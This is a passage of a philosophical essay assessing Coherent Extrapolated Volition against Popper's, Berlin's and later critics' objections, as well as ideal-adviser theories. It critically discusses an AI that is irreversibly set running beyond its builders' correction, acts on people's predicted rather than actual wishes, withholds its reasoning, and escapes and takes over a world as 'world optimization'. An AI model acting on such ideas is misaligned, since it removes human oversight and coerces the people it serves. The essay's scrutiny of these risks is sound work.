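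A cynic may object that somebody has to decide how to combine people's wishes, so the builders will always be imposing their own will. Arbital's entry responds by asking what the "least jerky" option would be. If the builders like volcano lairs and have the AI give everyone one, they are being jerks to everyone who doesn't want one. If the AI gives people exactly what they ask for, some will hurt themselves with foolish wishes. If it extrapolates only what the builders' friends would want, everybody else loses out. That leaves extrapolating what everyone would want and acting where they agree.

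In his essay, Yudkowsky answered an objector he called Dennis, who thinks fairness means that Dennis should own the world. Yudkowsky noticed that people raised this objection on Dennis's behalf and never on their own behalf. He invited their advice, but said he would delete their names from it before reading it. Someone who can't recommend themselves as ruler of the world has little reason to recommend Dennis, and will probably want a general rule that treats people alike.

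He conceded that the programmers would still have an enormous effect on the future, since someone has to decide to hand decisions to humanity. But he expected their choices to be technical ones about mathematics, training and what the AI optimises, not about Democrats and Republicans or whether France or Germany gets Alsace-Lorraine. If the AI's random starting numbers happened to determine who became ruler of Australia, he proposed to choose them by rolling thirteen dice.

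The joke makes the programmers' influence sound more like luck than it is. In the toy calculation about the lake, the choice to count or ignore clarity changed which group had more weight. Programmers can make such choices in good faith and still favour some people over others. The argument gives them a reason not to favour themselves deliberately, but it doesn't make their influence small.

### Terrorists who know they might be wrong

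People occasionally asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He considered this exactly as bad as filling it with smiley faces, and thought well-meaning researchers with venture capital were far more likely to cause such a disaster first.

He then made the question harder by supposing that the terrorists are brilliant enough to solve the technical problems and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but they also worry that they have misunderstood something and that their AI will horrify future Muslim scholars.

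One proponent imagines an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence, and asks what advice the proponents could give that would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam. Another suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says. But he would never take that advice, and he might misread the Qur'an if he did. The advice must be general enough to correct errors that people don't know they are making. The best way to persuade him to take it would be to point out that he would want them to follow it too.

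Yudkowsky, who fitted their description, applied the same test to himself by asking what advice he would give the terrorists and then following it. He thought the terrorists would tell him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more and had grown up farther together with humanity. Since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, they would ask him to include the whole world. Only a quarter of the world was Muslim, so they would also want him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they would expect to be far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam. He guessed that neither side would know what to do about long-distance wishes, and that both would leave the matter to people's medium-distance volitions.

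Both sides can accept the procedure because each expects to like the result. Bostrom illustrates this with a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would like a compromise that let girls go to school only until ninth grade. But each could accept CEV, believing that people who were better informed and less prejudiced would agree with them.

Arbital's entry compares disagreement over an AI's values to two scientists disagreeing about the mass of an electron. One says 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other says a millionth of that. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure, or with a compromise that both consider false. They could still agree on an AI that weighs the evidence by sound rules and reaches its own conclusion. According to the entry, this is easier to agree on before the AI has produced an answer.

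An electron has a mass whether or not scientists agree about it. The comparison works for values only if there is likewise something for well-informed people to converge on. Even then, the Taliban member and the humanist can't both be right about where the extrapolation leads, and whoever found out early that they had lost would have a reason to fight again. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this, since he didn't want terrorists to discover beforehand that everyone would end up an atheist, in case they tried to interfere.

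CEV leaves other reasons to fight in place. Bostrom pointed out that even if a rival had promised to build CEV, groups might go to war because they doubted that the rival's AI would work as promised. A commenter on Arbital's entry objected that giving everyone equal weight greatly reduces the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter argued that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement.

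Yudkowsky limited his claim to projects whose members feared being wrong and didn't want to start a fight. He wasn't sure whether two such projects would have anything to fight over, but thought they could agree not to care as long as they didn't know. This is reasonable, but it leaves out people like Dennis, who would be the most likely to start a fight.

### First aid, and a fee for speculating

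Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only emergency first aid from the AI, and this part of the case sounds least like social design. When a correspondent asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself without outside help, he replied that living under CEV for a while would give people "a breathing space to grow up". He saw a philosophical advantage in humanity never handing its destiny to an external god, though he added that he would prefer a humane god to being dead.

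Yudkowsky didn't want people to treat the AI as a moral authority. If it did something he disagreed with, he would consider that he might be wrong, but also that the extrapolation might be. He felt no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He thought an AI that argued with people, or showed them its reasoning, would harm them. He wanted people to invent their own philosophies. If they got used to asking their extrapolated volition instead, they might eventually have no other method left.

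Yudkowsky also tried to stop his readers from designing the future themselves. He warned them against "fantasies of the New World Order" and observed that many would-be revolutionaries spend their days in cafes writing constitutions for governments that will never exist. He feared CEV would make this worse because it was definite enough for people to argue over what humanity's volition would want.

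To discourage arguments about what CEV would output or what kind of world it would create, Yudkowsky required anyone who wanted to have them on the SL4 mailing list to donate to the Singularity Institute first. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $50 bought one month, $200 bought one year, and $1,000 bought a free pass until the Singularity. Past donations counted. People could point out problems and discuss technical questions for free, but he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding "which could be a problem if".

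This was a sensible way to keep a technical mailing list on topic. It is less helpful for judging whether CEV is safe, because that depends on what the AI would do. It is also hard to apply consistently, because the prediction that people would want only emergency first aid is itself speculation about CEV's output.

Bostrom was more neutral about the outcome. He agreed that people might want a superintelligence only as a safety net, so that they could make their own way and sometimes fumble. But if they wanted a paternalistic AI to supervise them, CEV would create one and put it in charge. CEV might instead help set up a democratic world government, or give each person resources to use as they pleased and prevent theft and assault in the background, much like a law of nature. The builders don't choose among these outcomes, which supports the claim that CEV is not a blueprint, but they also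 can't promise that the AI will be only a safety net.

### Why not tell the AI to do what is right?

Bostrom treated CEV as the main example of a broader approach he called indirect normativity, in which the builders give the AI an abstract condition that a good standard must satisfy and leave it to find the standard. He based this on a "principle of epistemic deference": a superintelligence will probably hold truer beliefs than people do on most topics, so people should defer to it whenever feasible. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), who reviewed the book, thought Bostrom favored CEV among the indirect methods, though only tentatively.

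An obvious alternative to CEV is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is, which Bostrom called moral rightness. One advantage over CEV is that the builders wouldn't have to decide how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, or what sort of society the extrapolated people grow up in together. Another is protection against human vice, because if extrapolated humanity turned out to want something odious, an AI following morality would refuse.

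Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what "morally right" means, and builders who gave an AI the wrong definition could cause a moral disaster. Bostrom didn't think this was a decisive reason to prefer CEV, since nobody knows how to write "the people we wished we were" in code either. There may also be no moral truths that hold independently of anyone's point of view. The builders could prepare for that by telling the AI to fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

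Bostrom's deeper worry was that an AI told to do what is right would succeed, because doing what is right might be very different from doing what people want and could be extremely harmful to them. He therefore considered a weaker version, moral permissibility, in which the AI would choose, from the actions morality permits, the one that humanity's CEV would prefer. If the instruction turned out to be confused, or there were no moral truths, the AI would shut itself down.

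How much this would help depends on which moral theory is true. If morality requires only that people respect a few basic constraints, CEV still has many options. But if an action is permissible only when no available alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

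Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for people and animals and letting the AI turn nearly everything else into hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure. Only a tiny fraction of the moral value would be lost, since about a hundred billion galaxies would still be converted, and the Milky Way could hold wonderful civilisations for billions of years. He admitted that he would be inclined to prefer this even if morality forbade it. He thought CEV would protect people better against a demanding morality, while an AI built to do what is morally right would protect them better against bad human wishes.

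He also considered handing more of the decision to the AI. The builders could tell it to do whatever they would have had most reason to ask it to do, or to take the "nicest" action available. If the AI understood "nice" in the intended sense, the instruction would amount to "do what I mean". To explain what that means, the builders would probably have to describe what they would choose if they were smarter, knew more and had more time to think, which is very similar to CEV.

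These comparisons assume that the AI pursues each goal as its builders intended. If it does, there is a good case for giving it a method of finding answers instead of the builders' own answers, which would make their mistakes permanent. With a method, at least some mistakes could be corrected. But this doesn't show that the method is safe. People who don't know enough to list what is good still have to define "knew more" and "thought faster", and an error there could distort what the AI takes everyone to want, including whether they want the error fixed. Yudkowsky accepted that an initial dynamic could work exactly as designed and still harm people. He didn't intend to trust any design until he saw that it worked.

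## Is it utopian social design all the same?

CEV may still be social design even though it leaves the answers to a procedure. The best-known account of utopian design, in the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), is about how reformers act as well as what they want. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he began writing in response to the Second World War and the rise of fascism, including in his native Austria, and wanted to explain the origins of totalitarianism.

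Popper distinguished two ways of reforming a society. Utopian social design, which he called utopian engineering, starts from a picture of the ideal society and remakes the whole existing one to fit it. In piecemeal engineering, reformers look for the worst present evils and correct them one at a time. They may still draw up blueprints, but only for single institutions such as health insurance or arbitration courts. If one of these goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can make adjustments.

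In Popper's account, utopian design applies a blueprint to society as a whole. It also needs central power: *The Politics of Democracy*, a review from 1951, quotes him as saying that it "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Its errors are too large to learn from, because so much changes at once that nobody can tell which measure caused which result, and rulers who have committed themselves fully to a plan discourage complaints about it. Popper thought that even a benevolent dictator would struggle to find out whether his measures were working. His alternative was an open society, which *Science and the Idea of Social Engineering (I)* (Gedutis, 2003) compares to science because both rely on criticism and are ready to admit mistakes.

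### How CEV compares with Popper's description

CEV has no blueprint for society. Its builders don't decide who should own what or who should govern. Yudkowsky did not rule out results that would appal people today, and he thought something about the future was guaranteed to horrify us. The possibilities he listed included a humanity that had abandoned private property and one that had copied everybody's mind into computers "whether they like it or not".

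CEV's lack of a blueprint is a weaker defence against the charge of utopianism than it sounds. *The Politics of Democracy* describes Karl Marx as a utopian engineer, despite his professed dislike of utopias. On the reviewer's reading of Popper, Marx discouraged research into how to design the forms of the new society because he believed history would create them. He was also, on this reading, willing to sacrifice the present to a supposed future. CEV leaves the form of society to extrapolation much as Marx left it to history. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the AI would have to get its answer from people's own minds and might find that no answer exists.

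CEV also applies to the whole of society, not just one country or institution, and the background rules it might change include ageing and death. But Yudkowsky expected the AI to do something closer to piecemeal reform. Popper had argued that people agree more easily about existing evils than about an ideal, and Yudkowsky similarly guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would coincide most where the need was most obvious. His rule that a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes" would also have favoured preventing definite harms over steering towards a particular future. Neither the guess nor the rule binds the AI, because the guess is a forecast and Yudkowsky had stopped treating the rule as part of the initial dynamic within two days of writing it down.

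The AI would have far more power than any government Popper had in mind. When people asked where CEV would get that power, Yudkowsky replied that a Really Powerful Optimization Process "could tear apart a god like tinfoil", and gave this as the reason for extreme caution. A human dictator needs soldiers, clerks and police officers, who can refuse his orders, but a superintelligence might not need anyone to carry out its decisions.

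Yudkowsky admitted that it would also be hard to hold anybody morally responsible for specific choices within CEV until people could vote directly, because perhaps no human had ever intended them. He was willing to credit the Singularity Institute and its donors with the general fact that problems were getting fixed. But someone who objected to a particular decision would have no official to complain to and nobody to vote out.

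Yudkowsky thought the programmers must at some point make their last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. They may call the project off before then, but afterwards they have no special role. He considered it their duty not to tinker with a running CEV, since that would amount to taking over the world. This rule stops the programmers from becoming rulers, but it also removes the people outside the AI who would be best placed to correct it.

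The AI is supposed to correct itself by predicting what people will come to regret. It could do this better than a human government in one way, because detailed models of people's minds could let it detect complaints that a dictator's subjects would be afraid to voice. Popper's remedy, however, depends on critics who are independent of the planner. Under CEV the same system would make the plans and predict the objections to them, so a fault in its model of people could make both wrong. Outsiders would have trouble finding the fault if the AI didn't display its reasoning, which Yudkowsky guessed would be better for people.

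Whether CEV is utopian design therefore depends on what the term means. CEV does not prescribe an ideal society, but it does concentrate the kind of power that utopian designers wanted, and more completely than any of them managed.

Proponents can accept this and say that CEV is necessary anyway. Popper's method works only if a society survives its mistakes, and Yudkowsky didn't expect humanity to survive a mistake with superintelligent AI. In 2004 he described the Earth as "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces". Proponents can argue that if somebody is going to build a machine that can remake the world, the alternative to CEV is an equally powerful machine with a worse goal.

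This is a serious argument, but it depends on a forecast that the first superintelligence will be too powerful for anyone to challenge. If several systems develop together and can check one another, or if governments can delay building them, piecemeal correction is still possible, and a team that started a CEV would give up that chance.

### Coercing people in the name of their "real" selves

Popper's objections are mostly about rulers who make mistakes. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin raised an objection that applies even to a ruler who is right. He made it in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969), a lecture he first gave at Oxford in 1958. The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library describes it as the most discussed and most contested of his texts.

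Berlin was attacking the idea that each person has a "real" self, usually wiser and more rational than the everyday one, and that only the real self's wishes deserve to count. In a passage reprinted by the Open University, he warned that anyone who accepts this idea can "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" and bully, oppress or torture people on behalf of selves those people may know nothing about. Berlin thought that overriding someone's wishes because you claim to know what is good for them is different from claiming that they have really chosen it. He complained that the second claim confuses what a person would choose if he were something he is not yet with what he actually wants.

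That comes uncomfortably close to describing extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky treated rejecting the plan to murder Steve as part of what Fred wants, although the living Fred would need years of growth to agree. When a correspondent asked what would happen if somebody disagreed with the CEV, he answered that arguing with your own extrapolated volition is silly and also harmful, because you would be "rationalizing counterarguments against a good answer". He added that the extrapolation might be wrong and that he would keep his own opinions. Still, the first part of his answer implies that people who disagree with the AI mostly just haven't yet reached the conclusions they would come to with more growth.

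Yudkowsky saw the danger in one person acting on another's extrapolated volition, so he wanted a human helper to stop at the point where the friend being helped would no longer readily agree. He exempted the AI from this limit: "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies. Different precautions apply."

An AI might be free of the poor judgement and the urge to meddle that make people unsafe in this role, but Berlin's objection would still apply, because it isn't about inaccurate predictions. Suppose an AI knows exactly what Fred would think after fifty more years of learning. It then knows something about a Fred who doesn't exist yet, and the present Fred still hasn't chosen anything. The diamond story hides this because Fred would agree at once. The further an AI extrapolates, the less likely the present Fred is to agree so readily.

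Yudkowsky noted that society recognises some "dangerous exceptions" to the rule about friends, such as parents and children. CEV in effect extends this exception to every adult alive. He described CEV as giving humanity time to grow up, and expected direct voting to take over once people were "grown enough to handle it". Parents' authority ends at an age fixed by law, and other adults can step in if they abuse it, but under CEV the AI itself would judge when people were ready to vote.

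CEV differs from the doctrines Berlin had in mind. His oppressor believes he already knows the true goal of human life, whether that is happiness, duty, wisdom or a just society, and finds it in everyone's real self. Under CEV, the AI is supposed to start from each person's own mind and let that person's standards decide what counts as an improvement. This protects people as long as the builders haven't put their own goal into the definition of "the people we wished we were".

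CEV doesn't rule out coercion, and Yudkowsky never claimed that it did. A correspondent, Christian Rovner, told him it didn't sound right that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design an initial dynamic that allows this. He had once been a libertarian who would rule out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but after more thought he was no longer sure. He suspected that a life in which nobody could affect anyone else without permission would lose much of human nature.

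An AI could avoid Berlin's objection by telling people what it thinks they would come to want and leaving the decision to them. This would be slow and would sometimes fail, as when Fred tells the genie to stop arguing. But Yudkowsky rejected this approach, and not only for emergencies. He guessed that an AI that argued with humanity would do harm, and he wanted one that would "shut up and help". Even a tyrant who claims to speak for people's real selves has to make that claim in public, where they can dispute it.

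### The politics that comes before the machine

Berlin began his lecture by remarking that if people agreed on the ends of life, the only questions left would be technical ones about means, which experts or machines could settle. He thought that anyone who puts their faith in some event that will transform the world must believe it will turn political problems into technical ones.

CEV seems to rest on a similar hope. Yudkowsky expected the programmers' choices to concern mathematics and training methods, not the disputes people fight over. In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Bruiger (2021) objects to efforts to give AI human values in general because they propose "to substitute a technical project for a social one", when people could directly take up the political work of getting along with one another. He prefers AI tools limited to particular tasks, with humans deciding how to use them.

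A proponent could reply that people have been trying to get along for thousands of years and that the machines may arrive before they succeed. That is a reason to work on the technical problem, but it doesn't solve the political one. Somebody still has to decide which team may build the AI, what happens to its rivals, and who can order it to stop.

Bill Hibbard, whose plan to train machines on human happiness Yudkowsky had criticised, pressed this point a year after the essay came out. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he complained that Yudkowsky advises readers to ignore politics but doesn't say what they should do instead. He inferred that the Singularity Institute planned to build the first true AI itself, which he found hard to imagine given competition from Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

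If the institute did get there first, Hibbard expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison for continuing or publicising their work. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, Davida received the same treatment because his work threatened the government's ability to read other countries' codes.

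Hibbard's best argument is about what happens if CEV fails safely. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to suspend itself or shut down if it couldn't work out what humanity wants. Hibbard asked how this would stop someone else from building a superintelligence by another method, and it wouldn't. A safe shutdown protects people from that AI but not from the next one, which they may have less time to deal with. Hibbard also doubted that politics could solve the problem, because he thought voters would benefit so much from smarter machines that anyone campaigning to stop them would probably lose.

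Yudkowsky avoided politics because he thought it distracts people. He believed that shouting about it feels like progress because human minds evolved in tribes of about two hundred, and that it makes no difference whose values a designer prefers until somebody solves the technical problem. This is a good reason not to spend years debating whether CEV would favour Democrats or Republicans, but a poor reason to ignore laws, funding and competition between laboratories. Yudkowsky's own plan requires a careful team to finish "before anyone else throws something together", and politics has a good deal of influence over how many teams compete and how quickly they work.

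Hibbard also objected that the essay assumes a "final" state of human history, when history looks like an endless process. He partly misread it, because Yudkowsky used "final" for a procedure that would no longer choose to rewrite itself, and didn't think humankind would use CEV forever. But the essay does allow for permanent arrangements. Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced the initial dynamic would include a bill of rights, and that it might bind every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later". Hibbard preferred a continuing exchange between the superintelligence and humanity to a volition computed in advance. That is closer to what Popper wanted, although it doesn't fix the problem with Hibbard's own choice of happiness as the goal.

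### Who is promising utopia?

Other critics think the whole effort to build very capable AI is utopian. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make this case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could handle almost any intellectual task. They trace the ideal back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive among people who want to build AGI. They add that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies centralise power and escape accountability. In their view, nobody can properly test a system that is meant to do everything. They want researchers to work instead on systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

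Yudkowsky would agree that most attempts to build such a machine are reckless, and the history of an idea doesn't show whether a particular proposal is safe. The argument about testing is harder for him to answer. People know beforehand what it means for a bridge or a medicine to work, but a correct answer from CEV might look like a failure to its builders, as the example of the Greeks showed.

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba directs a similar criticism at Bostrom and the academic field of existential risk studies. Grba describes a "techno-utopian" mixture of three beliefs: that people should use technology to improve on human nature (transhumanism), maximise well-being across all of space and time (total utilitarianism), and give priority to the effects of present choices on the very distant future (strong longtermism).

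Grba objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that never makes major technological progress. He also accuses the AI community of presuming that people's values are compatible and can be "neatly harmonized". He argues that the remedies in this field tend to be totalitarian. His example is Bostrom's discussion of a world in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that "freedom officers" can send drones or police to prevent a catastrophe.

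The charge about harmony doesn't fit CEV, which is supposed to act only where extrapolated wishes agree. CEV also doesn't tell an AI to maximise well-being. The freedom tags are more relevant. Bostrom offered them as one of several options, solely to keep civilisation from being destroyed, and they come with no vision of an ideal society. Yet they would require more control over daily life than most utopias. So people can sincerely call a scheme a safeguard and still be asking for the powers that worried Popper.

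Grba's complaint about the definition is also fair, because Bostrom counted the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as an existential disaster. People who say that CEV protects against existential risk may mean that it would keep everyone alive, or that it would keep the future from falling far short of the best possible one, which is a much larger promise.

Some of CEV's supporters encourage this confusion. In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, graded possible futures and reserved the top grade, "Strong Utopia", for those that realise at least 95% of the future's potential value. A universe full of glorious human civilisations, where people's lives are meaningful and far fewer bad things happen for no reason, might reach only the second grade, "Weak Utopia". A universe full of people living about as well as a fairly happy person did in 2022 would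 be "Pretty Good". He thought that giving up superintelligence permanently, even if humanity could do so, would be a catastrophic mistake.

Soares was grading how much value a future contains, not drawing up a blueprint for how people should live in it. He expected the best future to look unrecognisably alien, and he thought a well-built AI might set up some guardrails and hand many decisions back to humanity. But on his scale, an outcome that would delight most people can still count as a huge loss.

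An example with numbers shows the danger in this way of counting. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* defines one future as twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better one and extinction within a few hundred years is as good as getting the other for certain. Suppose the best future is twenty times as good as a comfortable, peaceful world. Then a 5% chance of the best future, with a 95% chance of extinction, is as good as having the comfortable world guaranteed, and at 6% the gamble is better. The essay explains why near-best futures are hard to reach and doesn't recommend such a bet. But anyone who believed the figures and reasoned only from them would have to take it, and this is the kind of sacrifice of the present to the future that Popper's readers feared.

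In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wanted to protect both the six billion people then alive and the "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" to come, with stars and galaxies as cities. He didn't put the future lives first simply because there would be more of them, since he thought the people already alive carried the "seed complexity" from which everything later would grow. But it is unclear how much risk to living people he would have accepted for the sake of future ones.

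### Steering the future or sharing it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that AI may be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't want a universe full of paperclips. But he distrusts the view that the main task is "getting the utility function that steers the future right". He thinks liberalism, in the broad sense of tolerance, rights and respect for other people's boundaries, is often a more promising guide.

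He imagines a growing group of people in an ordinary liberal society whose main interest is making paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they keep their paperclips in their own garages and backyards. Their neighbours may think this is a waste of a life, but liberals would see no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors or fans of noise music. Liberalism requires people to leave each other certain kinds of space and to cooperate on fair terms, but not to share values.

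Carlsmith uses the example to separate two fears about AI that people often treat as one. The first is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments, which would violate boundaries in a way that justifies self-defence. The second is that AIs with different values will gain influence over the long-term future. This might not violate any boundaries if the paperclip makers grew rich through honest trade and turned distant galaxies into paperclips while everyone else kept large and secure territory. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly all reachable resources became paperclips, but he doesn't think preventing it would justify everything that people may do to stop a murderer.

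Carlsmith finds the opposite attitude in some of Yudkowsky's rhetoric. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer belonging to slow-moving aliens who had something like factory farming. He encouraged Fridman to think of taking over their world as "world optimization" rather than "world domination". Carlsmith points out that the example works because the aliens are causing terrible suffering. If they were only wasting their resources, he thinks a decent person would probably escape and leave them alone.

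Carlsmith gives CEV some credit as part of Yudkowsky's effort to find a less power-hungry ethic, since programmers who could have imposed their own values would instead consult everyone's. But he objects that the reasons for consulting all humans don't obviously apply only to humans.

A proponent could answer that CEV might produce the liberal world Carlsmith wants. Yudkowsky sketches a small set of background rules that leave the details of life to individuals, which looks rather like that world. If people care about boundaries, and would still care after learning more, their extrapolated wishes will include them. But the boundaries would then hold only because the AI had found enough support for them. In Carlsmith's description of Yudkowsky's world, only hard power and ethics can make anyone respect a boundary. People in a liberal society can usually rely on some of both, but if one AI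 has all the hard power, they have to rely entirely on its ethics.

Carlsmith recognises that liberal institutions work best between parties of roughly equal strength, and that Yudkowsky expects no such balance. But Carlsmith thinks there may be important stages on the way to advanced AI when humans and AIs have comparable power. Making fair arrangements then might spare people from having to trust any single concentration of power, "whether human or artificial". He doesn't claim that tolerance is enough, since a society could respect everyone's property and pass its laws democratically while love, beauty and even consciousness disappeared. Somebody would have to keep working for those things, and he disagrees with Yudkowsky largely about how much of that work to entrust to one agent.

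### A third category: viatopia

Besides bare survival and a finished utopia, a society could aim for a good position from which to decide. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this "viatopia". His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines it as a stage along the way at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares a society with this aim to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but can tell that a good education will keep options open.

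MacAskill rejects utopianism for much the same reason Yudkowsky rejected short lists of moral principles. Every generation has been confident about the perfect society, and its descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He also thinks Popper's piecemeal engineering is insufficient for the arrival of superintelligence. Many huge problems will come at once, and people will need a way to decide which to deal with first. They might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser and more secure. Solving whatever looks most urgent could lead them to take quick benefits that harm their long-term prospects.

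To work out what a viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows the idea of "primary goods" from the philosopher John Rawls. These are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that, to choose well, a society should keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. One version of this is the "long reflection", which he and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted earlier, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time working out what the best future would be.

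Viatopia is still loosely defined. *Why viatopia is important* quotes MacAskill as defining it as a state in which society "can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". A second definition, in which society is on track for such outcomes, is more demanding, because a society that can guide itself there may still choose not to, while one on track will presumably arrive unless something goes wrong. This definition brings back some of the ambition that the word was supposed to avoid. If near-best futures are as rare as MacAskill believes, keeping a society on track for one might take a lot of steering.

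Yudkowsky's hope that CEV would give people a breathing space before they moved on to something else fits this third category better than survival or utopia. So does the distinction between an initial dynamic, which only works out what people want, and a Nice Place to Live. But MacAskill's conditions describe living people who reflect, argue and change their minds. Under CEV, the AI would predict what they would conclude and begin acting on it before they had done so.

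MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. An all-powerful AI would satisfy that condition better than any constitution. But if people governed by a constitution decide they have made a mistake, they can argue for an amendment and win. Under CEV, they would have to hope that the AI's model of them led to the same conclusion.

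## Is there a fact about what a person would want if wiser?

A model of what people would conclude can be accurate only if there is a conclusion for it to match. Fred clearly has one in the diamond example, because he already wants the diamond and is only wrong about which box it is in. It is less clear that anything determines what Fred would want after fifty more years of learning, or with less hatred in him. This doubt applies even to a single person, apart from whether different people would agree, and moral philosophers were debating it long before Yudkowsky.

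### The ideal adviser

To work out what is good for you, several philosophers ask what a fully informed version of you would advise you to do as you are now. Being fully informed matters because you might want to drink from a glass that you think holds water but actually holds bleach. They ask about advice because what you would want if you were fully informed can differ from what is good for you now, as Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) explain in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If you are going to the cinema, it is worth looking up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of you already knows and has no wish to look.

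The philosopher Rosati (1995), who criticised these accounts, called them "Ideal Advisor" theories. The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, a person's rational desires are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no errors of reasoning.

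Roderick Firth used a similar-sounding idea, the "ideal observer" (1952), to explain moral rightness by the reactions of an impartial, all-knowing spectator, who could be anyone. An ideal adviser, by contrast, is always a version of you and advises on what is good for you.

Loeb (1995) traced the appeal of these theories to the intuitions that nothing can be good for a person unless it connects with what motivates her, and that her motives improve when she understands the facts. He thought the theories that combine these intuitions were untenable, but most people who hear the glass of bleach example are drawn to both intuitions.

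CEV applies much the same idealisation to each person. "Knew more" corresponds to full information, and "thought faster" to freedom from errors of reasoning. The likeness was already known in 2012, when Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended theories of this kind as a promising basis for machine ethics. CEV goes further by also changing the person's character towards what they wish it were.

Ideal advisers appealed to Yudkowsky because they sounded computable. In the discussion of Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, he compared the problem to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make "good moves" is useless, even with the explanation that good moves are wise and well informed. The programmer needs a definition that a computer can check, such as which positions count as a win. For an ideal adviser, an AI could build an accurate model of how a man makes decisions, replace his beliefs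 with its own better ones and run the model again. If he had been reaching for bleach by mistake, the model would now choose water.

### Lives that nobody can compare

The idea looks less computable when the choice is between whole lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the approach is unworkable because you can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. His example, which he returned to in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), was a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you might have, your adviser would have to experience each one as a person who had never kissed anybody, which is possible only once.

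*Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer gwern, reconstructs Sobel's argument and sets out the adviser's options. The adviser could study your possible lives from outside, but would miss what can only be learned by living them. It could live them in turn and remember them all, but after the first life it would no longer be the inexperienced person who was supposed to live the second. So Sobel considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers every memory at the end.

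He found two faults in this amnesia procedure. First, suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, particularly if your outlook has changed in the meantime. Someone who recovers the memory of a contented life as a monk, along with memories of a thousand other lives, may no longer be able to appreciate what made the monk content. Second, the procedure might drive the adviser insane. A theorist could require the adviser to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to you to speak for you would go insane, in which case no suitable adviser exists.

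Sobel had two further objections that don't depend on amnesia. The first is that there would be "too many voices". Your outlook changes over your life, so the idealised version of you at twenty may give different advice from the idealised version at sixty. Picking one moment as the authority seems arbitrary, combining the advice requires some way to weigh it, and showing that all the versions agree would take a substantial argument.

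His other objection is the most alarming for anyone who wants to put an ideal adviser in charge of a superintelligence. After experiencing near-perfection, your idealised self might see your actual life as you would see your own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead. It could reach that conclusion entirely because of the contrast, even if your life were perfectly good.

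This is part of a more general complaint, which Murphy (1999) quotes from Sobel's paper, that the limits these theories remove help make people able to value things as they do. In 2009, Sobel still considered accounts based on informed desires the most plausible available, though he agreed that serious problems remained.

### An adviser who has become someone else

Rosati argued against the adviser's authority over you. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and doesn't realize how uncomfortable this makes them. Her adviser must feel that discomfort to understand her options fully, which takes empathy she lacks. The adviser then cares about the friends' feelings and tells her to be gentler. But Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and this woman may not care what her more empathetic self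 wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like it.

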